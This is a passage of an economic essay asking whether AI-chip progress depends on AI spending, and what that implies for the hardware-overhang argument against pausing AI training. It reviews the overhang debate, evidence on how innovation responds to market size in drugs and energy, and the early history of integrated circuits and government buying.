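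The evidence against demand-pull is weaker than it looks, mainly because of timing. Schmookler found that patents followed investment by one to three years, and a response that fast could largely disappear inside Hötte's five-year periods. She also controls for earlier patents, which absorb any effect demand had already had. And companies often develop products for markets they expect. A foundry that prepares a node for future AI customers will patent first and sell later, so a test based on which came first will count its work as technology-push.

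Chips pose a further problem because Hötte adjusts output for price changes, and official price indexes for chips fall steeply as chips improve. Some of the measured growth in the chip market is therefore technical progress itself, which makes it less surprising that innovation predicts that growth.

Hötte notes that patents miss much of how technology spreads, and that her data cover only American manufacturing. She also found an exception to her general result, with weak signs that market growth and innovation encouraged each other in industries that patent heavily and whose patents are central to the network. Semiconductors very likely belong to this group.

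## Two views of AI chips in the overhang debate

People who argue about restricting AI seldom use the terms demand-pull and technology-push, but their predictions about chips usually rest on one view or the other. The disagreement matters most for the argument that a halt to AI training would be dangerous because it would create a hardware overhang. That argument has five premises:

1. A government, or an agreement between governments, halts AI training or at least the largest training runs.
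2. Chips keep getting better and more plentiful during the halt.
3. The halt ends suddenly.
4. Developers jump to much larger training runs than any before the halt.
5. A sudden jump in what AI systems can do is more dangerous than gradual progress to the same level.

Only the second premise can be tested against the history and economics of semiconductors. It combines a claim about better chips, which come from research, with a claim about more plentiful chips, which come from factories and orders.

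The other premises are also open to dispute. In *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Zach Stein-Perlman points out that a government could raise a limit on training gradually instead of lifting it all at once. Developers also might not catch up after a halt. In one simple model they return to the old trend at once, and in another they resume at the old rate, so a three-year halt leaves them permanently three years behind. Stein-Perlman expected something in between, partly because developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one.

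Nora Belrose (2023) argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a sudden jump in AI capabilities might be worse than gradual progress. When progress is gradual, each system is only slightly more capable than the last, and researchers can use systems they have already tested to help control the new one. A jump would leave them less time to notice and correct mistakes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, reject a stronger version of this reasoning in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that version, developers should advance AI as fast as they can, so that the smartest systems always need most of the world's computing power and no large stock of spare hardware builds up. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that intelligence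 probably has thresholds, so a system that needs much of the world's hardware might soon invent algorithms and chips that allow a thousand smarter ones to run. They also doubt that building smarter systems sooner would teach anyone how to make them safe.

Their reply mostly does not challenge the premise about chips. But they add that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast and then set out to build far more computing hardware. They mention this to show that his argument was an excuse, but it also suggests that the amount of hardware depends partly on what AI companies decide to buy.

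### Reasons to expect chips to keep improving

The simplest reason to expect chips to keep improving during a pause in AI development is that many people outside AI also buy them. Belrose argues that most pause proposals leave out chip research because it would be politically much harder to stop, given the wide use of GPUs in consumer electronics, business and science. She therefore expects GPU price-performance to "continue to double every 2.5 years", as it did between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computation after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

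The period she chose helps her case, because AI companies were small customers for most of it and the trend continued without them. But her argument about politics explains only why governments would allow chip research. Companies also have to pay for it, and they may cut back on permitted research if they expect fewer sales.

On LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, one commenter on RobertM's *Against “argument from overhang risk”* pointed out that Nvidia also makes graphics cards for video games, and that demand for chips to run existing models would keep growing even if nobody could train larger ones. Another expected existing commitments to delay any cut in chip research by a few years. A third thought that "limited supply chain and expertise" held hardware back more than demand did, which is close to a pure technology-push view.

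Long lead times support the point about commitments. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a significant fab upgrade takes about two years and that Meta's Hyperion data center, planned at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Much of the capacity that companies are already building would therefore arrive during a short halt. But if developers needed new data centers to use the better chips after the halt, the same lead times would slow them down.

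### An estimate of 64 times in three years

One LessWrong commenter estimated the size of the jump by imagining a three-year pause in which Nvidia releases three new generations of its top graphics card, the 5090, 6090 and 7090. The 4090 was four times as good as the 3090 at running AI models, so three such steps give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 times as much computation for the same money. The commenter then multiplied this by 64 for better algorithms and by 8 for budgets that double every year, which gives a total increase of about 32,000 times.

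The hardware figure is much too high, because Nvidia does not release a new generation of these cards every year. It released the 3090 in September 2020, the 4090 in October 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025, an average of one every 26 months. At that pace, three generations take six and a half years. The estimate also treats a gain in speed as a gain in speed per dollar, although each card cost more at launch than the one before.

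Replacing only the hardware figure and keeping the commenter's other two factors gives these totals:

| Basis for the hardware gain | Hardware gain in three years | Total jump |
|---|---|---|
| The commenter's three generations | 64 | about 32,800 |
| A fourfold gain every 26 months | 6.8 | about 3,500 |
| Epoch AI's comparison of the P100 and H100 (17 times in six years) | 4.1 | about 2,100 |
| Belrose's doubling every 2.5 years | 2.3 | about 1,200 |

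Even the smallest total would be a very large jump, but after such a short halt, most of the overhang would come from algorithms and bigger budgets, and better chips would contribute fairly little. Chips would matter more after a halt of ten or twenty years, but by then chipmakers would also have had time to respond to lost sales.

### How much a halt would stop

The same commenter expected any real pause to cap only the largest training runs. Another agreed and thought such a cap would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, because companies would keep buying chips and improving algorithms.

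The restraint that AI companies discussed in 2026 is milder still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) called for slower progress but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a six-week delay to one pretraining run, the initial stage of training a model, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, observes that AI labs still have to secure infrastructure for rapidly growing demand.

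Chips would very likely keep improving through a slowdown of this kind. But AI companies would still be buying them, so the improvement would not show that chip progress is independent of AI spending. Lifland favors a much stronger measure, which is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international deal. That could put far more of the chip industry's revenue at risk.

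### Reasons to expect chips to slow down too

In August 2023, RobertM argued that a pause would reduce demand for nearly every input to AI progress. Companies would invest less in better chips, chip factories, algorithms and the systems that support large training runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, so it might take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one. He would have been less surprised by a sharp jump after a pause that held back only one of these inputs.

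RobertM also questioned how much time safety researchers would lose to an overhang. People who worry about losing time with advanced models often expect the last stage before superintelligence to take only a couple of years. Researchers would lose much of that time only if developers used up the overhang within months, or perhaps a year, which he thought unlikely.

The commenters disagreed most about the chip shortage of 2023. RobertM took it as evidence that chipmakers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would be more cautious still if their largest customers cut orders. One commenter replied that factories take time to build, and that Nvidia, like any near-monopolist, could raise its profits by selling fewer chips. The caution seems to have lasted. In 2026, The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI* described makers of data center hardware as investing far too little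 to keep up with demand.

A shortage supports both sides to some extent. Cautious companies would probably scale back their plans after losing a major customer. But a chipmaker with more orders than it can fill can lose some without producing less, because other buyers will take the chips. So the size of the backlog would affect how soon a halt reduced production.

RobertM's point about talent is weaker for short pauses. One commenter thought a pause would deter people from entering the field only if it lasted at least five years and people worldwide expected it to continue.

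A more general argument applies whatever causes AI spending to level off. If chipmakers need ever more research to sustain the same rate of improvement, and AI supplies most of the growth in their revenue, progress depends on AI spending continuing to grow. One proponent suggested that gains in hardware efficiency would fall almost to zero if total spending on chips stopped growing. That seems too strong, since a constant budget still pays for research, and progress would slow gradually. A proponent also conceded that sales of phones and other devices might fund enough research to keep transistors shrinking. Those who expect the trend to continue doubt that extra spending has been a major factor in recent chip progress, though they accept that the effects of the AI boom may take many years to appear.

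### The search for overhangs in other technologies

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases in which something external, such as a law or a war, stopped progress in a technology while an important input kept improving. Engines are such an input for vehicles, as GPUs are for AI. After the interruption, progress should have been unusually fast until it returned to the earlier trend.

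Heninger examined several hundred graphs, drawn from 21 case studies by AI Impacts and a database with 135 entries on the cost and production of technologies. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again. He found no good example of an overhang.

The land speed record came closest. Progress stopped in 1939, when war diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and cars using them raised the record very quickly for two years. But it never quite returned to its old trend, and progress soon stopped again. The field was so small that nobody had bothered to put a jet engine in a record car sooner.

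Optical cables fit the expected graph better, with a clear trend, a pause and a rapid return to the trend. However, the pause had an internal cause, because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes at once. American Prohibition was an external ban that ended completely, but Heninger found no usable data on the cost of making alcohol before and after it. People drank less afterwards than before, so there is no sign that the cost fell suddenly.

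Readers proposed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted battleships until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. During the Second World War, the United States built warships extremely fast, including 141 aircraft carriers but only 10 battleships. Heninger found that total tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the US Navy and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He distrusted the data, which mixed warships with support vessels and seemed wrong by a factor of ten in places. He also thought that a navy's size mostly reflects how much its government chooses to spend, and that the war would have produced many carriers even without the treaty.

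Heninger argued that overhangs are rare partly because governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with other rules, and investors and skilled workers move elsewhere. He also doubted that an input would keep improving at the same rate if a major customer stopped buying it. Record-breaking cars use almost none of the world's jet engines, but AI is a major market for GPUs and the only one for TPUs.

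His negative result is weaker than the number of graphs suggests, because only a handful of technologies have had a long external interruption followed by a complete return to normal. One reader also objected that most technologies advance through research in their own field, which a pause stops directly, while AI may depend more on computing power, which could keep getting cheaper because of work done elsewhere. The land speed record, the one case with an external pause and faster progress afterwards, supports this objection, since the cars used jet engines developed for aircraft. But the comparison applies to AI only as long as buyers outside AI pay for most chip research.

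### An overhang that AI companies would pay for

The main overhang argument of 2026 concerns *AI 2040*, a scenario from AI Futures Project that recommends Plan A, a deal between the United States and China. The deal would largely hold back software progress from about 2030, while companies kept adding computing power and used it to make AI safer. The argument does not require chip progress to be independent of AI spending.

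Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) calls this growing stock of hardware "dry tinder". Computing power in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the scenario's estimate, each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year without this growth would take two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would take less than a day.

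Most of this hardware would have to come from making more chips. If price-performance doubled every 2.5 years, it would improve only 2.3-fold by 2033, and additional spending would have to supply the remaining factor of more than 40. The scenario has total computing power growing about fivefold a year until 2033. Actual computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

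This kind of overhang depends on somebody continuing to buy chips, so a government could limit it by restricting purchases and factories. Forethought leans towards banning new fabs and data centers while allowing slow, supervised progress in software. A government could add hardware later, but it would find it very hard to persuade anyone to destroy hardware that had already accumulated.

### Where the two sides part

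Both sides could accept that chips have many buyers and that chipmakers care about sales. They disagree mainly about how strongly research responds to revenue, how much of the relevant revenue comes from AI, and how much of that AI revenue a halt would remove. Scherer found a clear response to market size across industries, while Hötte found almost none. A cap on the largest training runs might remove very little AI revenue.

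The delay before a loss of revenue slows chip progress matters as much as the size of the loss or how strongly progress responds to it (the elasticity). Suppose AI supplies 60% of the revenue behind chip research and a halt removes that 60%. Existing plans would keep price-performance doubling every 2.5 years for three years, and then the pace would fall by an amount that depends on the elasticity.

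| Length of halt | Gain if research does not respond | Gain if elasticity is 0.25 | Gain if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | 3.6 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 years | 16 times | 11 times | 5 times |

With these invented figures, the two views imply the same gain after a three-year halt, but gains that differ by a factor of three after a ten-year halt. If the halt removed only a quarter of AI revenue, the gain after ten years would still be twelvefold, even with an elasticity of 1.

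People in the debate also switch between the price of chips and the cost of making them. If sellers cut their profit margins during a halt, developers could buy chips at the lower prices and keep them. But if developers waited and all ordered at once when the halt ended, sellers could raise their margins again, and chips would be cheaper only by the reduction in production cost.

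## How strongly invention responds to market size outside chips

Scherer and Hötte both compared industries, which makes it hard to tell whether a large market caused the inventions or resulted from them. A better test would use a market that grew or shrank for reasons unrelated to its technology. Medicine has several such markets, because populations age and governments change what they pay for regardless of scientific progress.

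### Drugs for an aging population

Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), used the aging of the American baby boom. Young people are the heaviest users of antibiotics, for example, while the middle-aged are the heaviest users of antivirals. As the baby boomers grew older, the potential market for some drugs therefore grew relative to others. Acemoglu and Linn sorted drugs into 33 categories and calculated a potential market M for each:

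M = sum over age groups of (share of income the group spends on the category × total income of the group)

They took the spending shares from a household survey of 1996–98 and applied them to the whole period from 1970 to 2000. M therefore changes only when an age group gets larger or richer, not when a better drug attracts more users. They compared M with the number of drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved in each category over each five-year period.

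A 1% larger potential market was associated with about 6% more new drugs, including generics, which are copies of existing drugs. Without generics, the increase was 3.8%. For the 442 drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, the increase was 3.5%, or 5.8% using the size of the market five years later.

The elasticity of 4 looks high because it measures the response to potential market size rather than to sales. In a separate survey of doctors, drug use rose by about 4% for each 1% rise in potential market size. Dividing the elasticity of 4 by this figure gives an elasticity close to 1, so the number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to the actual market. This conversion is the weakest step because, as Acemoglu and Linn acknowledge, some of the extra use probably came from the new drugs themselves.

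The estimates are also imprecise and sensitive to which drugs are included. For drugs other than generics, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 6.1. Excluding antibiotics lowers the estimate to 1.7, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

New drugs arrived at about the time their market grew, or up to five years before. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, companies seem to have responded to changes in the market 10 to 20 years ahead. They could foresee demographic changes that early because the people who will be 60 in twenty years are already 40, whereas chipmakers would get no such warning of a halt to AI training.

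### A lower estimate from worldwide sales

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found an elasticity of innovation to market size of only 0.23. They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and counted only drugs with a new active compound (new chemical entities). They measured market size as the revenue these drugs earn over about twenty years, estimating unobserved years from the typical sales pattern of similar drugs.

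Revenue depends partly on how good the drugs are, so Dubois and colleagues used only the part they could predict from population, national income and deaths from the relevant diseases. A new heart drug can raise sales of heart drugs immediately, but it is unlikely to change the number of deaths from heart disease within the four-year periods they studied.

Their estimates range from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on the method. When they assumed that every class of drug responds equally, they got 0.10. The headline figure of 0.23 is the average across classes when each has its own elasticity.

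An elasticity of 0.23 means that one more drug requires over four times as much additional revenue as an average drug earns. Dubois and colleagues estimate this at about $2.5 billion over the drug's life, or $203 million a year for twenty years. They checked the figure against the cost of developing a drug, which was $800 million to $1 billion. If production and marketing take half of revenue, a drug has to earn $1.6 to $2 billion to break even, so $2.5 billion is plausible. The dollar figure depends on the method, though, since their 2011 draft had almost the same elasticity but put the required revenue at $1.8 billion.

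Dubois and colleagues use a model of competing companies to explain why the response might be less than proportional. Each company pays a fixed cost K to develop a drug, and the number of drugs N grows until the last one only just breaks even. If m is the number of potential patients,

N is proportional to √(m/K)

In this model, doubling the number of patients gives only 41% more drugs, because more competition lowers prices. Revenue also grows by only 41%, so with competition alone, the number of drugs would rise in proportion to revenue, an elasticity of 1. An elasticity below 1 means the cost of developing each drug rises as the market grows. Companies may be spending more to make each drug better, or they may have used up the easier ideas.

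### Why the two estimates differ

The gap between 4 and 0.23 comes partly from different definitions of the market. Acemoglu and Linn's elasticity of 4 is a response to potential market size, while Dubois and colleagues' 0.23 is a response to actual sales. When both are based on actual sales, the elasticities are about 1 and 0.23. Dubois and colleagues objected that an elasticity of 4 would mean each additional drug is cheaper to develop than the last, which is hard to believe, but they treated the 4 as a response to revenue.

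Different definitions of innovation explain less of the gap. Acemoglu and Linn's main count includes new versions of old drugs, which are easier to develop than new compounds, but their estimate for drugs with new ingredients is nearly as high. More of the remaining gap may come from the source of variation in market size. Acemoglu and Linn rely on the ages of Americans, while Dubois and colleagues use populations, incomes and deaths in 14 countries. Chance may also play a part, because Acemoglu and Linn's estimate and its conversion to actual sales are both imprecise. Dubois and colleagues' estimate is much more precise. When they assumed the same response in every drug class, they could easily rule out an elasticity of 1.

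The choice matters a great deal when a market shrinks. To find the effect of a 30% loss, raise 0.7 to the power of the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Basis | Change in innovation if the market shrinks by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Dubois and colleagues, same response in every class | −4% |
| 0.23 | Dubois and colleagues, average across classes | −8% |
| 1 | Acemoglu and Linn, converted to actual sales | −30% |
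| 4 | Acemoglu and Linn, potential market size | −76% |

The last row is easy to misuse because, by Acemoglu and Linn's conversion, a 30% fall in the potential market for a drug would correspond to a fall of about three-quarters in its sales. The third row is the better fit for a forecast that starts from a 30% loss of revenue, as chip forecasts normally do. In the one-company model from the section on demand-pull, an elasticity of 0.23 means that doubling research yields about 14% more innovation, and an elasticity of 1 means about 41% more.

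Both studies compare drug categories with one another and remove whatever affected all categories in the same period, a limitation that matters for AI. If companies moved researchers from drugs for the young to drugs for the middle-aged, this would count as a response to market size in both studies, even if total research stayed the same. When Acemoglu and Linn stopped removing these common changes, their estimate for non-generic drugs dropped from 3.8 to 0.22. They attribute part of the drop to other things that changed over time, but also warn that total research may respond to market size quite differently from its composition.

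### Vaccines and energy prices

Most companies could see demographic change coming, so Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied three American policies that came as a surprise. In 1986, the government created a fund that protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991, it recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. In 1993, Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, began to pay for flu shots. The policies raised the expected profit from new vaccines against six diseases or groups of diseases. Finkelstein compared these with 26 diseases that the policies did not affect.

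Companies started about 1.2 more clinical trials a year for each affected disease. The earlier average was about 0.5, so she describes the increase as 2.5-fold. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted until the data ended in 1999. The hepatitis B and flu policies raised expected revenue by $518 million and $98 million a year. At $16.2 million per trial, companies spent about 6 cents more on research for each additional dollar of annual revenue.

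The response differed by stage of research. Finkelstein found no increase in approved vaccines during the first six years, then 0.3 to 0.4 more approvals a year for each disease from the seventh year on. She found no clear effect on animal testing or patents, which come earlier in development. Companies seem to have moved more existing candidates into expensive human trials without doing noticeably more basic work. But her data on animal testing were much poorer than her data on human trials, so she may have missed an effect.

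Dubois and colleagues report a similar pattern from a study of Medicare's later coverage of prescription drugs, in which a 1% larger market led to 2.8% more early-stage clinical trials. They point out that if the additional trials fail more often, the number of useful drugs may rise much less than the number of trials.

Evidence from energy concerns prices, so it bears on Hicks's argument that expensive inputs direct invention. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used American patents from 1970 to 1994. According to his 1999 working paper, he sorted them into 22 energy technologies, from solar power to the reuse of industrial waste heat, and measured each technology's share of all patents. A general increase in patenting leaves this share unchanged, so it rises only if inventors turn towards energy.

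Popp found that higher energy prices led to significantly more energy patents. Patent applications responded quickly, following the current year's price more closely than earlier prices. But patenting in most of the technologies he studied peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argues that this happened because inventors had used up the best opportunities. He measured the quality of existing knowledge by how often later patents cited earlier ones, and found that it also had a strong effect on patenting. Leaving it out made the effect of prices look too small, because research was becoming less productive just as high prices encouraged more of it.

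Energy prices also affected the kind of improvement. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study of air conditioners sold at Sears, which became much cheaper between 1960 and 1980 but hardly more efficient. In the 1980s, after energy prices had risen, they became much more efficient while their cost barely changed.

### The experience curve

A larger market may also reduce costs through production itself. The learning curve from the section on technology push, which relates unit cost p to cumulative production X, is also called the experience curve or Wright's law, after the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright. In logarithms, with an added trend that depends only on time t, it becomes

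log p = a − b·log X − c·t

Here b measures how much experience reduces cost, and c measures how much cost falls each year regardless of experience. When production grows at a steady rate g, the logarithm of cost falls by about b·g + c a year, and only this sum can be estimated from the data.

As an invented example, suppose production grows by 40% a year and unit cost falls by 20% a year. Starting from a cost of 100, three explanations that fit this history equally well predict very different costs ten years later if production stops growing:

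| Cause of the past decline | Production keeps growing | Production stays constant | Production halves and stays there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience alone | 11 | 41 | 56 |
| Half experience, half time | 11 | 21 | 24 |
| Time alone | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Reverse causation adds to the problem, because lower costs attract buyers, which increases production. One simulation study found that whenever buyers respond to price, a standard analysis would wrongly show that experience lowers costs, even if costs depended only on time.

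Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided both problems by studying American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of price. Production also rose steeply and then fell, so cumulative production did not follow a steady trend. Ford's production of the M-20 armored car, for instance, reached 400 a month in September 1943 and fell sharply by the following spring, yet the labor needed for each car kept declining.

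Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly records of labor per unit for ships, aircraft and vehicles, unit costs for more than 500 products, and price indexes for ten categories of contracts. They attributed about half of the cost decline to experience and half to a time trend common to all products. The split varied widely by product, and experience hardly affected the cost of some.

"Experience" in this study also includes anything else that grows with production, such as new machinery and research. A study of Liberty ships, the cargo ships the United States mass-produced during the war, found that much of the apparent learning came from additional capital. The time trend may also partly reflect demand, because the whole economy was mobilizing and some of the improvement shared by all products may have come from the war effort.

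### How far these results apply to chips

Drug research is more like designing AI accelerators than developing a new process node. A drug company can move researchers from one disease to another, much as a chip designer can move engineers from accelerators to phone processors. Losing the AI market could therefore cause a large fall in accelerator design, the kind of change these studies measure, but a much smaller fall in total design work.

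A process node serves accelerators, phones and many other products, whereas a heart drug has no use in the market for antibiotics. The loss that matters for a node is therefore the fall in its total sales. If AI chips brought in 40% of a node's revenue and AI companies cut their orders by three-quarters, the node would lose 30% of its revenue, as in the table above. Even then, companies could not protect their research by moving it to another category, because every category of advanced chip needs the node.

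An average elasticity is a poor guide to the next node because only a few companies can develop one, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines. Drug estimates combine thousands of separate decisions, and across that many, a somewhat smaller market produces somewhat fewer drugs. If the chip market shrank by 30%, the few companies involved might continue with almost no delay, or they might postpone a node by years because they no longer expected to recover its fixed costs.

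Chips and drugs both have long lead times, so the seven-year delay Finkelstein found is probably a better guide to the effect of lost AI orders than her estimate of a 2.5-fold increase. But the policies she studied made markets more profitable, whereas lost orders would make them less profitable, and companies may cut research faster than they expand it.

The wartime results suggest that lower chip production would slow the decline in costs without ending it. However, the armed forces often bought the same model for years, while chipmakers regularly replace one generation with the next. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of memory chips in which production experience carried over to the next generation in only two of seven cases. Where experience doesn't carry over, lost orders would make the current generation more expensive but have little effect on the starting cost of the next one. The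 same study found that memory makers learned a great deal from one another across national borders, so the cost effect would depend more on the whole industry's output than on one company's lost orders.

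## What government buyers and computer makers did for early chips

The US government bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits sold. By 1967, other customers, above all computer makers, were buying more than the government. This history is consistent with both accounts of innovation. In the demand-pull version, missiles and spacecraft needed small, reliable electronics, and government money led to the creation of the chip. In the technology-push version, engineers worked out how to make a chip, and the government then found a use for it.

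### Who paid for the invention

The armed forces had wanted something like the integrated circuit for years. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a paper from the research institute RAND, cites a 1952 study in which faulty vacuum tubes kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working properly. Transistors were more reliable, but new equipment used so many parts that it still failed too often, frequently at the connections between parts. One possible remedy was to build electronics as a solid block of layered materials with no connecting wires, which the British radar engineer G. W. A. Dummer proposed in 1952.

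Each American military service paid for a different solution, and none of their programs produced the integrated circuit. The Army spent $26 million between 1957 and 1963 on packing separate components into small modules. The Navy backed circuits made from thin films. The Air Force backed "molecular electronics", in which a block of material would do the job of a whole circuit without having a separate part for each component.

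Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit in September 1958. He had no government funding, though he knew of the military's interest, and his company apparently had only military customers in mind. The IEEE Spectrum article *July 1958* calls the design in his patent application unworkable because its wires arched above the surface of the chip. In 1959, Robert Noyce of Fairchild came up with a better way to connect the components. His colleague Jean Hoerni had invented the planar process, which builds transistors in flat layers, and Noyce saw that a factory could use it to lay down the connections as a metal film.

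Fairchild developed the planar process privately. Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an official account from about 1965, gives Air Force management much of the credit for the integrated circuit but concedes that Fairchild developed its first circuits without government support.

As in Rosenberg's examples, demand explains why engineers searched for a solution better than it explains when they did. By 1958, the need and the basic idea were both at least six years old, but engineers had since learned to purify silicon and make good transistors from it. The prospect of military sales still mattered because it gave Texas Instruments a commercial reason to pursue Kilby's idea.

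### Apollo and Minuteman II

After Kilby showed that his circuits worked, the Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to develop them. Much more money followed because, in 1962, NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer and the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile.

EEJournal's *The First ICs on the Moon* (2024) reconstructs the Apollo decision from purchase orders. The MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo computer had earlier ordered 64 hand-built logic gates from Texas Instruments, at $1,000 each, for a Navy missile. It was still waiting for them in February 1962, when it ordered 100 gates from Fairchild at $43.50 each and received them within days. In April, it paid $29.10 each for 200 more.

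That December, the computer's designer, Eldon Hall, persuaded NASA to switch to integrated circuits, although none had yet flown in space. He built the whole computer from one type of gate, so that large orders for a single part would improve its quality and lower its cost. The program eventually bought more than 200,000 of these gates and more than 800,000 of a later two-gate version. At one point it was taking 40% of American integrated circuit output.

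To extend Minuteman II's range without reducing its payload, the Air Force could either fund an expensive program to develop new propulsion or use lighter electronics. Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 custom circuits for the missile, which by 1965 had overtaken Apollo as the largest user of integrated circuits, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

Private buyers were more cautious. IBM, the largest private customer of every major chipmaker in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers. Slomovic gives these figures for American sales, in millions of dollars:

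| Year | Total sales | To the government | To other buyers | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Prices fell fastest while the government was almost the only customer. Leonard Maier, who ran General Electric's semiconductor department, reported that quotes for late 1964 were about $3 a gate on orders of nearly 100,000. By November 1965, a two-gate Fairchild chip cost 99 cents, according to Electronics World's *The Integrated-Circuit Industry* (1965). These prices somewhat exaggerate the fall in cost, because MIT's first orders were tiny and the gates were not identical.

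Maier expected that at $3 a gate, a computer made with integrated circuits would cost less than one made from separate components. History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit* dates their first use by a computer company to 1964, when Scientific Data Systems shipped its SDS 92. IBM followed in 1969. Most commercial buyers therefore arrived after the government had paid for the expensive early years, which is good evidence that its orders made costs fall faster. EEJournal suggests that without those orders, the integrated circuit might have reached the mainstream as much as a decade later. That guess is probably high, since every computer maker was exploring the technology by 1964.

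### Orders and research grants

In 1964, Noyce, then general manager of Fairchild's semiconductor division, described two effects of military money. He said the government's initial spending of about $2 million had grown into about $100 million of research and development, most of it paid for by companies. Military agencies also offered a waiting market, which gave suppliers a reason to finish development and build factories.

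The two effects are hard to separate. Sales of integrated circuits had totaled only about $20 million by the end of 1963, so the industry had spent roughly five times as much on research as it had earned from selling them. Companies must have been spending in expectation of future orders. Noyce's 50-to-1 ratio therefore makes the research grants look more powerful than they were. It also leaves out the services' unsuccessful programs, of which the Army's modules alone cost $26 million. Noyce, who sold chips to the military, also overestimated how long it would dominate the market. He thought military and space uses might still take 55% of output in 1970, but the government's share had fallen to 37% by 1968.

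Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry*, concluded that government purchases did more for the industry than government research money. From 1955 to 1961, the government spent $66 million directly on semiconductor research and on improving production. Over the same years, by Slomovic's figures, it bought about $842 million worth of semiconductors.

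The government was also better at buying than at choosing whose research to fund. In 1959, it gave 78% of its research money to Western Electric and eight makers of vacuum tubes, which together had only 37% of semiconductor sales. When it bought devices, it cared mainly about who could deliver, and newer companies supplied 69% of military purchases. The government put $5 million into research on silicon transistors, but the successful one came from private work at Texas Instruments. Fairchild's planar process then made obsolete most of the production lines the military had helped fund.

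Europe and Japan offer a rough idea of what might have happened without the military's orders. Companies there served mostly consumer markets and concentrated on germanium transistors, which were cheaper than silicon ones. The American military was willing to pay more for silicon because it works over a wider range of temperatures. Langlois and Steinmueller think that without military revenue, American companies would have developed the technology at about the same pace and in the same direction as their foreign rivals.

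Silicon transistors also show that sales volume alone did not determine prices. American sales rose from 1 million in 1957 to 274.5 million in 1965, while the average price fell from $17.81 to $0.86. Counting from 1957, cumulative sales doubled about nine times, and the price fell by about 29% per doubling. Germanium transistors outsold silicon ones every year in that period, but their price fell only from $1.85 to $0.50. This was partly because their makers began with more experience, so cumulative sales doubled fewer times, but germanium was also physically unsuited to the planar process. Demand determined how quickly cumulative sales doubled, while technology strongly affected how much costs fell with each doubling.

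### The loop between chips and computers

Langlois, in *Computers and Semiconductors*, describes how demand from computer makers replaced government demand. Cheaper chips made computers cheaper, so people bought more computers. Computer makers then bought more chips, which lowered the cost of chips again. Computers were already an important market in 1963, when their makers bought $41.6 million worth of transistors, slightly more than the makers of all consumer products combined. The military bought $119.2 million worth that year.

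By the end of the 1960s, the industry could grow with less government money. Government purchases of semiconductors of all kinds fell from $303 million in 1967 to $193 million in 1971, a drop equal to a tenth of the 1967 market. Total sales still grew from $1.1 billion to $1.5 billion over the same period, and Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971.

This is the closest early test of what happens when a leading buyer cuts back, and chip progress did not visibly slow. But the government had become a minority customer before it cut its spending, and computer makers increased their purchases by more than the government cut. A halt to AI training would resemble this case only if other buyers' demand were growing fast enough to replace the lost orders.

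### How much chipmakers learn from production

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how chip sales affected production costs. They studied DRAM, the main working memory of computers, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. The data covered seven generations of chip, from 4K (about 4,000 bits) to 16M (about 16 million bits).

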